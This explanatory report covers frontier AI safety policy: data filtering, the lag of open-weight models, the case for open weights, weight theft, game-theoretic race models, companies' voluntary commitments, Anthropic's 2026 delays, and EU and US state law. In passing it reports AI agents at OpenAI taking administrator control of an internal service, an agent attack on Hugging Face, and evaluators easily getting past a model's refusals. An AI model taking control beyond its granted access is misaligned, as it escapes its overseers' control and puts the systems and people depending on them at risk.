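A model that never learned a fact can still use it if a user supplies a document containing it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did well on the same kind of biology questions when given a relevant passage to read. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's handling of the subject, helped prevent this. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

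Filtering also seems to work poorly against harmful tendencies, such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect it works better on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. If so, it should protect better against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because a model that writes and repairs software well has learned much of what an attacker needs.

Partial filtering may achieve little even in biology. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biological datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI trained without the same reduction.

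### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

If attackers cannot get past the safeguards on the best hosted models, they can wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated the average wait at four months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the wait for cyber abilities at four to seven months.

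| | Epoch AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | General capability, combined from many benchmarks | Short cyber tasks and simulated attacks on networks |
| Open-weight models | The highest-scoring one available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese |
| Lag | Four months on average | Four to seven months |
| Earlier estimate | Three months on average, from January 2023 to October 2025 | Six to ten months, for models released from January to September 2025 |

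Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open-weight model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. Even that may be too short, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve public scores. The comparison also leaves out closed models without enough public results, which can include the strongest ones if their developers hold them back. The lag also varies by task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

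On AISI's 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI probably also underestimated the open-weight models slightly, since it did not tune its methods to them. Safeguards were hardly an obstacle; DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI easily got past the refusals.

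The two earlier estimates suggest opposite trends, with the gap growing slightly in Epoch AI's and shrinking in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI). They can both be right, because general ability and cyber ability can improve at different rates. In December 2025 AISI estimated the general gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data, so the range for 2026 is not a dramatic change.

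The lag roughly limits how long a developer can protect the public by restricting access to a closed model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight model of similar cyber ability would appear between August and November. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A later joint test by AISI and CAISI gives some reason to think open-weight models may take longer to catch up. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, did better than GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but remained far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block requests for offensive work.

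Six months is enough to fix one flaw, but by October the defenders working with Anthropic had fixed only a small share of those they had found. A longer lag would help, but at that pace most of the flaws would still be unfixed when a comparable open-weight model arrived.

### The case for open weights

Independent research is probably the least controversial argument for publishing weights. A researcher who has the weights can study a model's internal activity, repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model, and publish the results without asking its developer. The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI admitted in 2026 had to negotiate over each of these. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models so that outsiders could study how missing knowledge affects a model, which they could not do through a hosted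 service.

Open-weight models also compete on price. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other three, but a cheaper, weaker model is good enough for many everyday tasks. Low prices also help attackers, especially if they plan to repeat an attack many times.

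Privacy matters most to organisations that cannot send their data to a supplier. If the regional hospital in the earlier example ran an open-weight model on its own computers, patients' records would never leave the building. The hospital could also adapt the model to its own work, and no supplier could change or withdraw it.

Open weights also address the political objection to leaving a few companies in control of AI, because they give smaller firms and other countries an alternative that nobody can switch off. Running the largest models still requires expensive computers, but a university or a small country can rent computers more easily than it can train a frontier model.

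Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, accepts much of this case even though his company's frontier models are closed. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, he calls Google a "huge proponent" of open source and says that publishing research speeds up progress. He then asks, "How do you stop bad actors repurposing general purpose technology for harmful ends?"

#### Weighing the benefits against irreversibility

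A developer can host a model first and publish the weights later, but it cannot take back weights it has published. Waiting therefore has value in itself, which depends on how likely the model is to have an undiscovered danger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that open weights bring 10 units of benefit a month beyond what a hosted service offers, and that the model stays useful for 24 months. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden danger that would cause 3,000 units of harm once the weights were public. Publishing immediately brings 240 units of benefit and 300 of expected harm, a net loss of 60. If the developer instead hosted the model for six months first, it would find the danger, if there was one, 80% of the time. It would then publish in 92% of cases, with 18 useful months left. The expected benefit falls to about 166 units and the expected harm to 60, a net gain of about 106.

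If the chance of a hidden danger is only 1%, publishing immediately is better because it gains 210 units, compared with about 173 for waiting. The example assumes that the developer can prevent the harm while it hosts the model, which is too optimistic. It also leaves out other developers. If someone else has already published an equally dangerous model, waiting gives up benefits and prevents little harm.

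Evidence from 2025 supports the view that some open-weight releases add little risk. gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, and an open-weight model that Alibaba released less than two weeks earlier scores 145.8, although the margins of error overlap. The laboratory trial with novices, which used models from mid-2025, found no statistically significant benefit from having a model.

That evidence does not apply to stronger models. By January 2026 the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 had scored 148.2 on the index, about the same as o3 (147.3), the closed model OpenAI had used for comparison five months earlier. Evidence of actual misuse is also poor, because nobody can monitor private copies.

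The case for publishing a model's weights is strong when the model is no more dangerous than those already available, but much weaker when it would be the first open-weight model to give substantial help with a catastrophic attack. That release would add the most risk and make later ones look harmless by comparison. Many of the benefits of openness do not depend on being first, because independent researchers, hospitals and small firms can do a great deal with a model several months behind the frontier.

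### When somebody steals the weights

A developer that keeps its weights private can still have them stolen. The result resembles an unplanned release, except that the public gets none of the benefits. The thief may also keep the weights secret, so the developer may not learn of the theft until much later, if at all. Whoever steals a frontier model gets it without the lag of several months.

RAND's scale, published in 2024, ranks the security of weights by the strongest attacker it should usually stop.

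| Security level | Attacker it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who work alone and look for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Leading states' hackers in most of their operations |
| 5 | The most capable states' hackers in operations they give top priority |

The security standard that Anthropic has applied to its most capable models since May 2025 is meant to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers. It is not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, so in that respect it falls short of level three on RAND's scale. Anthropic recommends that the industry reach level four for models that could help create new biological weapons, but does not promise to reach it itself. Google recommends security slightly above level two for models at its critical levels for weapons, cyberattack and manipulation.

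These statements mostly describe goals, and an outsider cannot tell from a goal how well a company would withstand a real attack. Anthropic's commitment does not cover a determined operation by a leading state, the attacker best able to use stolen weights.

Model weights are so large that defenders can make them slow to steal over a network. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. If a company limits the data leaving its secure servers to one megabyte a second, a thief would need nearly 12 days to copy the model. Anthropic uses limits of this kind. They give security staff time to notice an attack, but they do not help against an insider who can raise the limit or carry out a disk.

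Stronger security also slows research, because staff need access to the weights to train and test models. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI took administrator control of an internal service, so companies now have to protect the weights from their own agents as well. A developer that does not publish a dangerous model still has to guard the weights for as long as it keeps a copy.

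## Why competition weakens safeguards, and what voluntary restraint has achieved

Most safeguards take time or money. Classifiers block some honest customers, monitoring agents in training takes about a fifth as much computing as the work itself, and each extra week of testing delays sales of the new model by a week. A developer without competitors can absorb the expense and delay, but one with a close rival may lose customers to it, and the public may end up using the rival's less careful model.

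### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each finished a model that needs three more months of safety work. Each can hold its model back until that work is done or release it now. The table gives invented values for the four possible outcomes.

| | B holds | B ships |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A ships | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

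Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to ship a model or hold it back. If B holds, A gets a payoff of 4 by shipping and 3 by holding. If B ships, A gets 2 by shipping and 1 by holding. A gains one by shipping whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both ship and get 2, although both would get 3 if they held. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless or underestimates the danger. Exchanging promises to hold doesn't help if nothing happens to a developer that breaks its promise.

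A penalty for shipping early can change the result. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Once it exceeds 1, holding is better whatever the rival does. A fine of 4 therefore works only if the chance of being caught is above 25%. At 20%, the expected penalty is 0.8, so shipping early is still slightly better.

Now suppose the penalty applies to A but not B, perhaps because B is in another country. B still ships. If A's expected penalty is 2, A gets 0 by shipping and 1 by holding, so it holds. That is less than the 2 it would have had with no rule, while B gets 4 and the public still gets an unready model. A would have good reason to oppose such a rule unless it also covered B.

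Developers release many models, so they can also punish each other. Suppose each holds until the other ships, then ships in every later round. A developer that ships first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later one, so it does at least as well by holding if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But this requires that each developer can see what the other did and that both expect the contest to continue. A developer that thinks its next model could settle the contest for good has little reason to fear retaliation.

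### Racing to the Precipice

Real developers choose how careful to be, as well as whether to release a model. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models the choice of how careful to be. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

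The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 minus the "enmity" between them. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning but adds a risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance when safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams. With μ and enmity both at 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half when there are two teams and one fifth when there are five.

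Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1, meaning that a team gains as much from dropping all precautions as from the largest possible advantage in capability.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 |
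|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a disaster more likely throughout the table. An exception occurs when each team knows only its own capability, and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and they are less likely to win when they have many competitors. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger.

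More surprisingly, teams are safest when they have no information about capabilities. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and it keeps only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, so disaster follows nine times out of ten. This result covers knowledge of rivals' capabilities but not of their precautions, which developers would need to know about to keep an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

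The model leaves out courts, customers and governments, and it assumes that every team judges the danger correctly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe. The least cautious of them may then determine the outcome for everyone.

#### How much of the danger comes from the race

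In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons why competing laboratories go too fast. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. Each laboratory also bears only part of the danger its speed adds, because a catastrophe would destroy what all of them have at stake. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

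| Situation | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories with no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three laboratories under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a published scenario, so the model is not evidence for either figure. It is more useful for comparing the causes. In the model, removing the prize for speed reduces the chance of catastrophe to 12%. If each laboratory instead took into account all the danger it creates but still competed for the prize, the chance would be 33%. The two causes reinforce each other, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first.

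Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly. If the restraint is small, whether they slow down at all depends on the size of the prize. Gan further finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its research findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Publishing findings is different from publishing the weights of a finished AI model. In practice, publication is delayed and also reaches foreign rivals, whom Gan's model leaves out.

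These results are about idealised laboratories, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence about people. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and they responded to their opponent's earlier moves. Their appetite for risk alone did not explain their choices. Players in an experiment risk far less than a company does, but the result suggests that a developer's promises are least reliable when the developer is behind.

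### When restraint can pay

The two-developer game can have a different outcome if shipping an unready model hurts the company that ships it. Suppose shipping alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4. A developer now does better by holding if it expects its rival to hold, but still does better by shipping if it expects its rival to ship. Both holding and both shipping are stable outcomes, and a promise to hold that the rival believes may be enough to reach the better one, where both hold. Much of the disagreement about voluntary restraint is about which of these two games developers are playing.

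Two older models show that a developer's incentive to be careful depends on who gets hurt. In *To regulate or not* (2019), only the developer that skips precautions suffers the setback, so every developer has a selfish reason to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster harms everyone. Embarrassing faults, such as an excessively flattering chatbot, are closer to the first case, while a pandemic that begins with a misused AI model is closer to the second.

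Customers can also punish carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a chance that people discover a developer ignoring precautions, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. With the original values of the two-developer game, holding is the better choice against a rival that holds if the chance of discovery is above 25%, and against a rival that ships if it is above 50%. So customers' distrust works best where most developers are already careful. In practice, customers can see a model's price and abilities more easily than the security around its weights, and most victims of serious misuse are not the developer's customers.

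Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, covers those victims in principle. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care but doubts that this is enough to ensure safety. Mowshowitz also considers liability vital but insufficient, because the incentives are misaligned. A court cannot collect more than a company is worth, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs the company no more. Victims may also struggle to prove that the harm would not have happened without a particular model.

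#### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition then pushes other companies to adopt them. In this strategy, the careful company publishes detailed risk analyses and safety techniques that others can use, and it attracts staff who care about responsible practices. Amodei distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

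Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down about this reason, and says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. He thinks something similar sometimes happens with customers. The recruitment claim is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and can choose where to work, but Amodei gives no figures and does not name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz adds that candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite whatever Anthropic values, which could mislead its competitors about what matters to recruits.

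Rivals have visibly copied Anthropic at least twice. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar policies after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in September 2026 OpenAI matched its promise of embedded evaluators within a day. In both cases, rivals copied the promise more fully than the substance. SaferAI gave the median safety framework a score of 18%, and some of OpenAI's evaluators have much less access than its employees.

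An earlier case counts against the theory. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway. According to TIME, the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay lasted about six months. The delay did improve Anthropic's standing among people who worry about AI safety, many of whom took it as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money. But this reputation helps the public only if Anthropic uses it to change what others do.

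Amodei admits a tension in the strategy, because a company has the most influence when it leads the field, but leading also makes the field move faster. Mowshowitz objects that by leading, Anthropic draws others into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He thinks the first race does not justify the second, because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

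### What happened to earlier promises

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which had been the strongest promise in any of the major safety frameworks. In the two-developer game, the pledge was equivalent to promising to hold regardless of what rivals did, even if that meant a payoff of 1. Dropping it may be more honest than leaving in place a promise the company would break, as GovAI argued, but it gives rivals one less reason to expect restraint.

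Other companies included reservations in their frameworks earlier. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google's 2025 framework made the company's adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

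These clauses make each company's commitment to its safeguards conditional on its rivals keeping theirs. That is the sensible strategy in a repeated game, since it gives rivals something to lose, but it works only if everyone can tell when a rival has broken the arrangement. Under these clauses, the company that would benefit from relaxing its safeguards also decides whether a rival's are good enough. A mistaken judgement could lead companies to relax their safeguards one after another, each in response to the last.

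Developers have dropped some promises without mentioning rivals. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force had no detailed tests for whether a model was approaching the fourth. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy and that the current policy stated capability thresholds for the fourth level. The company had discussed the change in a marked-up document on its website but did not highlight it in its main list of revisions.

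Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, offers a general defence of such revisions. He compares early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases to find out what is wrong with it. Research rigorous enough to get the rules right the first time could take decades, so he would judge companies by how often they revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they left open. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. His argument is a better defence of a company that changes a rule because it measured the wrong thing than of one that drops a rule just as it is about to become a burden, and outsiders often cannot tell which has happened.

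In 2023, AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where eleven of them scored zero. Some may have had good security without disclosing it, so the scores measure only visible compliance, but that is also all a rival can judge when deciding whether to reciprocate.

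### From private promises to calls for a common pace

During 2026 several developers began to argue in public that no company could slow down enough alone. In June Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In the same week OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, should set the rules. A summary by Fudan University describes a conditional pause in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop together, subject to verification, because one that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

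In July, over 1,100 employees of frontier laboratories, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main objections. Critics saw the statement as an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour, as a display of virtue, or as naive about China. They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

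The two-developer game partly answers that last question. A developer can sincerely prefer that everyone hold back their models and still release its own when nobody else is bound to wait, so it can consistently ask for a common rule while competing. But the same argument could be used to excuse any amount of racing, and it doesn't apply to precautions that require little sacrifice. Despite this reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic later paused parts of their own work without waiting for the government.

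*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. Amodei believed that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous agents from the models they had then. Current models show many of the relevant faults, and he thought an extra year or two to study them before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

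His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common standards and limits on pace among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. The second and third steps were the ones that would change the pace, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first. It could take that step alone because a company can admit evaluators without losing much ground to competitors.

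Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and supported independent evaluation, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. The technology analyst Ben Thompson called the proposal unrealistic and thought it mostly served political control of AI.

#### The White House Accord

Seventeen days after the essay, six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names them as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, nor did Amazon's founder.

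The one-page agreement asks each company for four layers of control:

- technical and operational controls on what its models can do and how they behave, including a check that they do not break into systems unintentionally
- an internal team that tests whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of reports

Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company can choose an evaluator and a standard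 that suit it. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, and the document leaves open whether its measures could later become law.

The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so it leaves the payoffs in the two-developer game almost unchanged. Gan's model suggests that better safety work would still help. If every laboratory devoted 25% of its computing to safety instead of 5%, and still raced, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Part of the benefit would be lost because the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by putting more computing into making their models more capable. The figures are illustrative, but the response is familiar from other fields, where people with safer equipment often go faster and lose some of the added safety.

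An outside auditor could still make an agreement easier to keep by showing each developer what the others do. In November, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. It said that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". To help establish a shared measure of progress, it also began publishing its models' perplexity, which reflects how well they predict text. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which publishing such figures would usually increase the danger, because rivals learn how close they are. That analysis doesn't include agreements, however, and companies can hardly agree on a limit that none of them can measure.

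### Anthropic's four decisions in November 2026

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed some of its work. Press reports often merged several decisions into one, but the decisions affect different models at different stages.

| Decision | What Anthropic is holding back | When it ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training | The start of training for its next, more powerful model | January at the earliest, at least six weeks later than planned | Smaller-scale research and all current products |
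| Pause in general releases | New frontier models that it has not yet released to the public | When its classifiers for misuse improve enough | Sales of models already released |
| Limit on internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | When further testing and stronger monitoring are in place | Limited use of that model |
| Waiting period | Use of a newly trained frontier model in research that would make later models more capable | 14 days after training | Use of the model in safety and security research |

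WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that no particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the new model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and had already moved dozens. These transfers may matter more than the dates, because the delay is useful only if people spend it on this work.

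Anthropic found that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require", according to the essay quoted in Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. This looks like a safety condition working as intended, since the lack of an adequate safeguard held up a release. The pause on general releases can cost Anthropic sales within weeks, whereas the delay in pretraining affects only a model that would not have reached customers for months.

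Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival would give up about two-thirds of its lead. Amodei expects the smaller-scale research to recover some of the lost time, though far from all of it. METR, which had examined Anthropic from the inside, estimated in early November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic now makes about as much progress in six weeks as it made in twelve the year before.

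The 14-day wait addresses the feedback loop that worries Amodei most. If a new model starts designing its successor on the day its training ends, nobody has had time to look for flaws it might pass on. Two weeks is usually enough to find obvious problems but rarely enough to build a new test. Amodei recommends that the law require a wait more than four times as long, and he calls the present rule an experiment.

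#### What outsiders can check

*Same Song, New Ticker*, from Tech Trenches, a newsletter critical of Anthropic, objects that outsiders cannot verify most of this. They never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. Anthropic will decide when its security and alignment are good enough. It also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait, and it has not promised to publish a log of how its staff use the new model.

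One piece of evidence comes from outside the essay. Anthropic told investors in a prospectus filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, that it had recently chosen to delay training a new base model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was real. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it as an example to the industry. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The filing doesn't show how long the delay would have been without the safety work.

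The share price does not show how much Anthropic sacrificed by delaying. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, so investors certainly did not treat the delay as a disaster. But index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons, which makes it hard to tell how much of the rise reflected investors' view of the delay.

METR's staff inside Anthropic are better placed than investors or journalists to check the company's account of the delay and the waiting period, because their brief includes its practices and they could in principle compare that account with its records. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge what counts as safety work, but Tech Trenches found no statement that anyone is checking the 14 days. Until someone reports on it, competitors have only Anthropic's word, which is a poor basis for slowing down in return.

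#### What was released in the meantime

Anthropic's restraint had not yet reduced what it sold to customers. The company released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the company had continued to release new models in recent months. These releases don't contradict the announcement, which concerns later models.

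Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. The releases came before Amodei's essay, so they were not a response to it, and Google may also have been holding other models back. But they show that Anthropic postponed its training run while a strong competitor was releasing models, which is the position with a payoff of 1 in the two-developer game.

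OpenAI responded the day the essay was published. It called for shared standards and asked every frontier laboratory to commit to never building superintelligence if that means giving up human control, but it did not announce a matching delay. Gan's model would predict roughly this response to one company's restraint. Anthropic has to decide in January whether to begin training or wait longer, and by then it will have a better idea of how much of its lead it lost in the first six weeks of waiting.

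## Making the same rules bind every developer

To enforce a rule on AI developers, a government needs four things. The rule must be clear enough for an outsider to tell when a developer has broken it. Someone must be able to detect the breach. Some authority must be able to impose a penalty or an order that outweighs what the developer gained by breaking the rule. The rule must also cover every developer whose competition would otherwise push the rest to take less care.

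Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example, sets a clear number of days but largely fails the other three tests, because it depends on Anthropic keeping its own promise and binds no other developer. Governments have more power than a single developer, but no existing law passes all four tests.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. The developer must also test the model (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

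The Act states these duties in a few lines, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet them. The code's safety chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs must write a safety framework, define in advance which risks it will accept, and normally send the Commission a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. The deadline for a first report on an incident ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show some other way that it meets its legal duties.

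The code is only moderately clear, because developers still set their own limits on acceptable risk, and these are as vague as their existing frameworks. A developer must reassess a model after a material change, but Kwon and Casper point out that the developer decides which changes are material. RUSI's commentary notes that the code requires "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term.

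The Commission has had powers to detect and punish breaches since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and require access to a model, which it can evaluate itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

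Whether the fine deters a developer depends on what it would lose by obeying. A developer with an assumed turnover of $60 billion a year faces a maximum fine of $1.8 billion. If obeying delays a new model by six weeks, the developer loses only the revenue that depends on that model, because customers go on paying for the old ones. Its total revenue over six weeks is about $6.9 billion. If a tenth of that depends on the new model, the delay costs about $690 million, well below the fine. Paying the fine becomes cheaper than delaying when the share exceeds about 26%.

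That comparison assumes the developer is certain to receive the maximum fine. If a developer puts the chance of a full fine at one in four, its expected fine is $450 million and the break-even share falls to 6.5%. The power to remove a model from the European market may therefore deter developers more than the fine does, since the loss continues for as long as the order stands.

The Act covers any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It exempts open-weight models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign laboratory with no European office or customers, and it can't withdraw weights that Europeans have already downloaded.

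### State laws in the United States

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but several states have acted. California and New York have similar laws. The table draws on the two statutes and on Kwon and Casper's January 2026 comparison.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Published, with a yearly review | Published, with a yearly review |
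| Internal use | Confidential summary of risks every quarter | Confidential summary of risks every quarter |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
| Register of developers | No | Yes |
| Largest civil penalty | $1 million for each violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

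Illinois enacted a third law, SB 315, in 2026. Amodei supported all three and describes them as transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their precautions but let them choose which ones to take.

The deadlines and the duty to publish are clear, but some rules on internal use depend on whether a company uses a model "extensively", a term that neither California nor New York defines. Both states are also poorly equipped for detecting violations. Developers send summaries of their assessments but keep the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries. California protects employees who report dangers, but this helps only if an employee is willing to come forward.

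The penalties are tiny for this industry. A developer with annual revenue of $60 billion earns $1 million in under nine minutes. A state's lawsuit could still damage a company's reputation, and repeated violations would cost more, but no developer would delay a valuable model to avoid a single fine of this size.

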